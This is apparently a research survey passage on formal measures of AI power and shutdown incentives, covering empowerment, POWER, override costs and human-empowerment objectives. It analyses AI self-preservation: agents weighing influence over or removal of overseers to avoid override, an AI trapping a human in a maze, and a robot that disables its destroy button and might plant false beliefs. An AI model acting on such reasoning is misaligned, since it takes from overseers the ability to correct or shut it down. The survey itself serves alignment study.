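The proof also requires that rewards are never negative. Suppose being off gives a reward of −5 once, while the alternative gives −2 on each of ten visits, for a total of −20. The agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down gives −2 and staying on gives −50, so the agent still shuts down. The same would happen with a robot that receives a negative reward for using energy at every step and gains nothing in return.

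The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. CoinRun fits this assumption badly. If the agent had received unrelated rewards for each unfamiliar state, it would probably not have gone straight to the end of the level. It seems to have learned a simple pattern and carried it over to new levels. Thorstad similarly objects that a model which wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Krakovna and Kramar call the random choice of goal a simplifying assumption and want future work to investigate how likely it is to hold. Until then, $n/(n+1)$ is a share of compatible goals, not the probability that a trained agent will resist shutdown.

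### Human override as a cost

Another approach avoids choosing a pool of goals altogether. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the possibility of human override acts as a cost on every goal within a broad class. The derivation is short. A goal that takes time to achieve requires the agent to keep running and to keep the same objective, and people may interfere with either. If the agent would achieve $X^*$ without any override, people intervene with probability $v$, and an intervention costs it $L$ on average, then it can expect

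$$X^* - vL$$

If $L$ is positive, this quantity falls as $v$ rises. With $X^* = 100$, $v = 0.1$ and $L = 50$, the possibility of override reduces it by 5.

Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" once its conditions are met, and most of its support comes from those conditions. The goal must require the agent's continued operation, and it must not depend on people's existence and welfare. The agent must also see no value in being overridden, either as evidence about its goal or as a way to catch its mistakes.

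Suppose that in the signal room, people may switch the agent off after it enters but before it reaches a room. The agent's loss from an override, $L$, is then the value of staying on minus the reward for being off. This loss is positive for 2/3 of goals if the agent sees the light and for half if it must commit in advance. These are exactly the goals that already favoured staying on. For the rest, $L$ is negative and an override helps. Clark's derivation uses no distribution over goals, so it avoids the dispute about which goals are likely, but it also can't show how many goals meet its conditions.

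The claim is stronger when people change the agent's goal instead of switching it off. Suppose an agent can see the light, and people replace its goal with a random one before it makes any choice. The new goal is equally likely to lead it to A, to B or to the off state, so its expected reward under the old goal is the average of the three rewards instead of the highest. That is a loss under every goal that doesn't value all three equally, including goals that favour being off.

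The agent may not resist an override even when it would lose points by complying. Clark compares four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing people, and removing them or their power to intervene. In the example, the agent expects to lose 5 points if it complies. Suppose an attempt to influence people uses 1 point and has a 50 per cent chance of recovering 4 of those 5, but also a 10 per cent chance of provoking an intervention that loses the agent 60. The agent gains 2 points on average from success, but it loses 1 on the attempt and another 5.5 on average from provoking people, because it would then lose 60 points instead of the 5 it already expected to lose. Complying is better. If the chance of provoking people were 1 per cent, the attempt would be slightly better than complying. The argument establishes that the agent has something to gain, but its choice also depends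 on the probabilities and losses involved.

Clark also tested whether AI models could derive the argument themselves. Clark gave eight models from different developers the premises, without the paper's terminology, and asked them to work out what followed. In 60 of the 79 answers, the models concluded that the agent has a reason to reduce the chance or impact of intervention. Six of the eight completed the full derivation in most of their answers. The premises already stated that overrides have no corrective value, so these results are evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises. Clark says they don't tell us about the goals of any deployed system.

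Clark accepts that the result can reverse when overrides have corrective value. The standard example is the off-switch game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that game, an agent unsure of its objective has reason to keep its off switch, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad.

An agent can also benefit from an off switch when it knows its goal perfectly but can't see what is happening. Suppose the agent in the signal room must commit to a button in advance, while a person who knows its goal can see the light. The person then knows which room the agent will reach, and switches it off if its goal ranks that room below being off. This never leads to a worse outcome for any goal. It improves the outcome for the third of goals that rank being off between the two rooms, because the agent gets either the better room or the off state. The share of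 goals that favour entering the signal room rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as if the agent could see the light.

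## What happens when other agents also act

The person with the off switch improves the agent's prospects without changing what the agent's own buttons do. How well an agent can do therefore depends partly on what others know and want, so measuring its options requires an assumption about how they will act. One can assume that their policies are fixed, that they respond to suit their own goals, or that they do whatever is worst for the agent.

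### Two agents and two bits

Suppose Kim and Lee each pick 0 or 1. The outcome is A if their picks match and B if they differ. As in the signal room, the better outcome is worth 2/3 to Kim on average and the worse one 1/3.

| How Lee picks | Kim's empowerment | Chance of the outcome Kim prefers | Kim's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, and Kim knows it | 1 bit | 1 | 2/3 |
| First, where Kim can see it | 1 bit | 1 | 2/3 |
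| At random, unseen | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last, to help Kim | 0 bits | 1 | 2/3 |
| Last, for an unrelated goal | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last, to thwart Kim | 0 bits | 0 | 1/3 |

If Lee picks first, Lee's bit works like the light in the signal room, so the 1 bit in that row is closed-loop.

When Lee picks last, Lee decides the outcome, so Kim has 0 bits of empowerment whatever Lee's preferences are, but Kim's average reward ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 depending on them. Empowerment correctly measures the effect of Kim's own choice but poorly predicts how well Kim will do. Average reward doesn't show whether Kim has control, because it is 2/3 both when Kim controls the outcome and when a friend does.

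The helper's row also depends on how Lee learns Kim's goal. If Lee already knows it, nothing Kim does affects the outcome. If Lee has to ask, Kim's answer determines the outcome and carries 1 bit of information.

If we let both of them respond to each other, which may seem most realistic, we don't always get a single answer. Suppose they pick at the same time and both prefer A. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Both picking 0 is an equilibrium, as is both picking 1, and either way they get A. Both tossing coins is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone, but then they get A only half the time. Kim's average reward is 2/3 or 1/2, depending on which equilibrium we assume.

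Turner first thought power in a game might be the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. By that standard, Kim can count on an average of only 1/3 if Lee sees Kim's bit before picking, or 1/2 if not, since Kim can then toss a coin. The standard doesn't account for whether anyone has a reason to oppose Kim.

### Agents that share a channel

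Capdepuy extended empowerment to several agents using the multiple-access channel, a model from information theory in which several senders transmit to one receiver. The agents are the senders, and the next state of the environment is the receiver. One example is the two-bit game, which Capdepuy calls the XOR channel, after the logical operation that tests whether two bits differ.

If the agents choose their actions $X$ and $Y$ independently, the information that both together carry into the outcome $Z$ is

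$$I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z) + \text{synergy}$$

When Kim and Lee both pick at random, the left-hand side is 1 bit, because their two bits together determine the outcome. The first two terms on the right are 0, because knowing only one of the bits gives no information about the outcome. The full 1 bit is therefore synergy, and measuring each agent separately would miss their joint control.

The two can share this control if they have a common signal, such as a clock. In even minutes, Lee keeps to 0 and Kim chooses freely, and in odd minutes they swap roles. Each then averages half a bit. Coordination can also increase the total. In another of Capdepuy's channels, the output matches the agents' bits if they agree and is random if they don't. Agents that choose independently can transmit half a bit in total, but agents that always agree can transmit 1 bit. A numerical search of small channels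 led to the conjecture that coordination can at most double the total.

Capdepuy then looked for Nash equilibria among agents that each maximise their own empowerment. In a competitive example, Kim has most of the control in one state and Lee has most of it in the other. The only equilibrium gives each agent about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although other policies would give each about 0.15 bits.

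The transition probabilities explain the loss. If Lee picks 1 in Kim's state, Kim can set the chance of staying there to either 0.2 or 0.8. If Lee picks 0, Kim's options narrow to 0.3 or 0.7. Lee picks 0 anyway because Kim will try to stay, and this lowers Kim's chance of succeeding from 0.8 to 0.7. Kim does the same in Lee's state. Each loses some control in their own state because the other is trying to leave it, and both would be better off if neither picked 0 in the other's state.

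In a collaborative example, both agents have more control in the same state. The best equilibrium gives each agent 0.50 bits, the most available, but three other equilibria are worse, the lowest at 0.16 bits.

Shared interests weren't enough in a larger example about climbing a mountain. An agent at the top can climb down to any level, so it has the most options there. A step up succeeds one time in ten without help and seven times in ten with help from an agent just above. When each agent's policy improved only its own empowerment, the agents typically reached 0.66 or 1.10 bits each. A search that maximised the sum of their empowerment usually reached 1.55, with the agents helping each other up. Capdepuy wasn't sure whether the difference came from the search method or from the one-step horizon, which is too short for an agent to take the later benefits of helping into account.

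Larger groups require further simplification. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses each agent's own future state as its receiver and treats everyone else's actions as noise, which makes each agent's empowerment an ordinary single-user channel capacity. However, the scores no longer reflect synergy, so Kim and Lee would each get 0 bits when both pick at random.

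### POWER in games

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to Bayesian games, in which players know their own goals but may be unsure of the others'. Each player $i$ has a type $t_i$, which fixes its reward function. A strategy specifies what the player does for each type it might have, and $\sigma$ lists everyone's strategies. If $f_i$ is the expected reward of player $i$ from taking action $a_i$ while the others follow their strategies $\sigma_{-i}$, then

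$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

This measure also uses the fixed-policy assumption. It measures how well a player could do, on average over its possible goals, if no other player changed strategy. The formula doesn't depend on the player's own strategy.

Their main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. Since the best action is at least as good as the one a player actually takes,

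$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \;\ge\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward of player } i \text{ under } \sigma\right] = c$$

The two sides are equal exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. At equilibrium, one player can have more POWER only if others have less.

For an example away from equilibrium, suppose Kim gets 1 for outcome A and Lee gets 1 for outcome B, so $c = 1$. If both always pick 0, Kim wins every time and has a POWER of 1. Lee also has a POWER of 1, because Lee could win every time by switching to 1. The total is 2, although only one of them can win. If both choose by tossing a coin, each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1.

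One critic objected that total POWER is therefore highest when everybody plays badly, even though the players have no more reward to share. The critic suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner defended the result because better play leaves opponents fewer mistakes to exploit. That is correct for each player separately, but the total may include opportunities that the players can't all use at once. Kim's POWER of 1 depends on Lee not switching, and Lee's depends on Kim not responding to the switch. The total is a sensible measure of the reward available to share only when play is near equilibrium.

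The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose interests partly coincide. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games as one extreme and common-payoff games, where everyone gets the same reward, as the other. If Kim and Lee both get 1 for A and both pick 0, each has a POWER of 1, and neither's comes at the other's expense. The follow-up conjectures a general relationship between how well the players' goals align and how scarce POWER is.

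### A human and an AI on a grid

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo tested the middle ground with experiments in which a human and an AI have unrelated goals. They wanted a version of POWER for agents that move repeatedly. They didn't define it through optimal play by both agents, because a game can have several Nash equilibria. Instead, the agents learn one after the other:

1. Draw one reward function for the human and one for the AI.
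2. Find the human's best policy in a world where the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Put the two policies together and calculate how much reward each agent can expect from every state.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, then average and normalise the results as in ordinary POWER.

The order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem not to learn at all. It also means the human never adapts to the AI. The human's score therefore reflects what an outdated policy achieves rather than the best the human could do, which makes it closer to the version of POWER that depends on what an agent knows how to do.

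Harris and Suo set the alignment of the agents' goals with a single number. With that probability, both agents get the same reward function, and otherwise they get independent ones. The number is then also the correlation between their rewards. In a 3-by-3 grid, where the agents can share a cell, there are 81 pairs of positions and so 81 states. Correlating the two agents' POWER across those states gave these results:

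| Correlation between rewards | Correlation between POWER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| About 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | About −0.5 |

When the human and the AI have identical goals, the human gains from the AI's freedom, and has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). When their goals are independent, the human has the most POWER in the centre with the AI in a corner, while the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. Harris and Suo call the negative correlation between the two agents' POWER in this case "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

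The agents in this grid can't get in each other's way, but the human still tends to have less POWER in states where the AI has more. This competition comes from assuming that each agent has arbitrary preferences about where the other one stands. Each agent has an independent reward for every *pair* of positions, so the human's rewards for all nine cells change whenever the AI moves. If each agent cared only about its own position, the human's POWER would depend only on where the human is and the AI's only on where the AI is, so the correlation between them across the 81 states would be 0.

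A larger experiment gives a more convincing mechanism. Harris and Suo put agents with independent goals in a 31-cell maze and again found a negative correlation. They then prohibited the agents from occupying the same cell. For short-sighted agents, this made the correlation less negative, because both agents had less POWER when they were next to each other.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the correlation more negative. The AI's POWER was highest in states where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was low in those states. This effect appeared quite suddenly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor. Blocking the corridor is worthwhile only for an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards.

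Harris and Suo describe these results as existence proofs from a handful of examples, and they note that the results also depend on the AI's initial random policy. A correlation can also be a misleading summary of alignment. Two agents' rewards may agree in almost every state, while the AI's favourite state, which a capable AI would head for, is one of the worst for the human. A negative correlation shows that states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, but it doesn't show that either agent will try to weaken the other.

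### Making human power the objective

An AI that cared about people's options would have no reason to trap anyone in a corridor. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes giving a robot this objective, which requires a measure of human power for the robot to maximise. The paper rejects empowerment as that measure because empowerment counts bits of influence, which have no clear connection to achieving goals.

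In their model, a goal $g$ is a set of states that a person might want to reach. The person's capability for that goal is 1 in a state that already satisfies it and 0 in a terminal state that doesn't. In any other state it is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount rate. Like Krakovna and colleagues' reachability, this is a discounted probability of arriving. The difference is that the expectation uses a model of how the person would really pursue the goal, mistakes included, instead of the best possible policy. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

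$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. A person who can reliably achieve any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with empowerment in a deterministic world. The exponent reduces the weight of unreliable options. For example, a person who chooses between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can achieve each of four goals with probability 1/2. This counts as 0 bits with an exponent of 2, but would count as 1 bit with an exponent of 1.

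In a one-step choice, individual power is at least as high as empowerment if the exponent is 1, the goals are the separate final outcomes, and the person is fully rational. In the noisy corridor, individual power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) \approx 0.85$ bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. Individual power can be lower than empowerment if the person makes mistakes, because empowerment doesn't account for them.

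This difference matters when a robot decides how many options to offer. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person is less likely to pick the option they want from a longer menu, and the best menu length is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the robot would offer 19 options, and the person would pick the one they want about 53 per cent of the time.

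The robot doesn't know the person's goal or try to guess it, so it can't simply deliver the right outcome, as the helper in the two-bit game does. But it can make itself predictable. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, encourages this by modeling a person who expects the robot to take the most harmful action that its past commitments still allow.

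Suppose Lee is such a robot. If it has made no commitment, Kim expects to fail with either bit and might as well pick at random, so Kim's capability is 1/2 for each outcome. With an exponent of 2, no discounting, and only A and B as goals, Kim's power is $\log_2(1/4 + 1/4) = -1$ bit. If Lee commits to picking 0, Kim knows which bit leads to which outcome, and Kim's power rises to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the pessimistic assumption for the incentive it creates, "not for realism".

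An objective based on human power doesn't make a robot indifferent to shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. For most parameter values, it would enable the pause button unless the person was too likely to press either button or depended too heavily on its help. It would disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It does this to protect the person's options rather than its own, but the person still loses the ability to destroy it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs would help the people achieve their goals.

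### From achieving goals to having influence

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig connected individual power to empowerment in November 2026, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. The link is what they call goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. For a person with goal $G$ who takes actions $\mathbf{A}$ and passes through the states $\xi$, they proved that

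$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

The floor $B$ comes from individual power. If people usually achieve the goal they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result. Fano's inequality then converts the observer's error rate into a minimum number of bits. This step assumes that all the goals are equally likely and that no sequence of states satisfies two of them.

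Goal revelation, $I(G;\xi)$, can't exceed the directed information from the person's actions to the states, because the goal affects the states only through those actions. The maximum of that directed information is closed-loop empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}$, so goal revelation can't exceed $\mathfrak{E}$ either.

In the noisy corridor, all four quantities are 0.53 bits. The chain does not hold in the two-bit game with a helper who already knows Kim's goal. Kim always gets the preferred outcome, so an observer learns the goal and goal revelation is 1 bit, but Kim's empowerment is 0. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the robot doesn't know the goal.

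Maximising a person's empowerment can make all of that person's goals unattainable. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and a board of seven switches unrelated to any of them. A robot must freeze either the switches or everything that leads to the goals, and the person then has three steps. The robot maximises the person's empowerment by freezing everything that leads to the goals.

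| What the robot leaves working | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of achieving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven or none at each of the three steps, which allows $8^3 = 512$ histories. With the goals, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which allows 13 histories. Empowerment is therefore more than 5 bits higher with the switches. A longer horizon or more switches would widen the gap without limit.

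POWER can have the same problem if it includes independent rewards for every arrangement of the switches. As with Ofer's action log, the remedy is to specify which differences a person might care about. Individual power requires this because its definition includes a list of goals.

A robot that maximises goal revelation can also fail because revelation doesn't measure whether people get the goal they pursue. Suppose an interface gives a person that goal nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a recognisable failure. With two goals, revelation is 0.9 bits. If the controls are swapped so that pursuing either goal delivers the other at the same rate, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Individual power does change, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

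Similarly, if Lee switches from always picking 0 to always picking 1 and Kim doesn't notice, Kim gets the worse outcome every time, for an average reward of 1/3. Kim's empowerment is still 1 bit and Kim's POWER is still 2/3, because both assume that Kim could respond to Lee's new policy. A capability score is lower only if its model of Kim includes the mistake. Such a score uses a prediction of how Kim will actually behave instead of assuming an ideal agent, so its accuracy depends on that prediction.

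Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in 1,000 randomly generated one-step environments that contain neither kind of failure. Each environment had 50 states. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. The paper compares this to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, since two random choices among 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. On average, the state with the highest floor also had more revelation than about 96 per cent of the states in its environment. The measures are therefore reasonable substitutes for one another in random environments,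 which are not designed to make them differ. Agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, and real environments have far more of both.

All of these scores concern one person. An assistant that increases its user's options may reduce somebody else's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite experiments in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the environments tested.

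Heitzig and Potham address this by combining everyone's individual power in a way that gives priority to those with the least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The number $\xi$ sets how strong the priority is. With $\xi = 1$, two people who have 1 bit each give a total of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total stays below 0 no matter how much the other gains. With $\xi = 2$, even unlimited gains for three other people who started with 1 bit each can't make up for that loss. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights.
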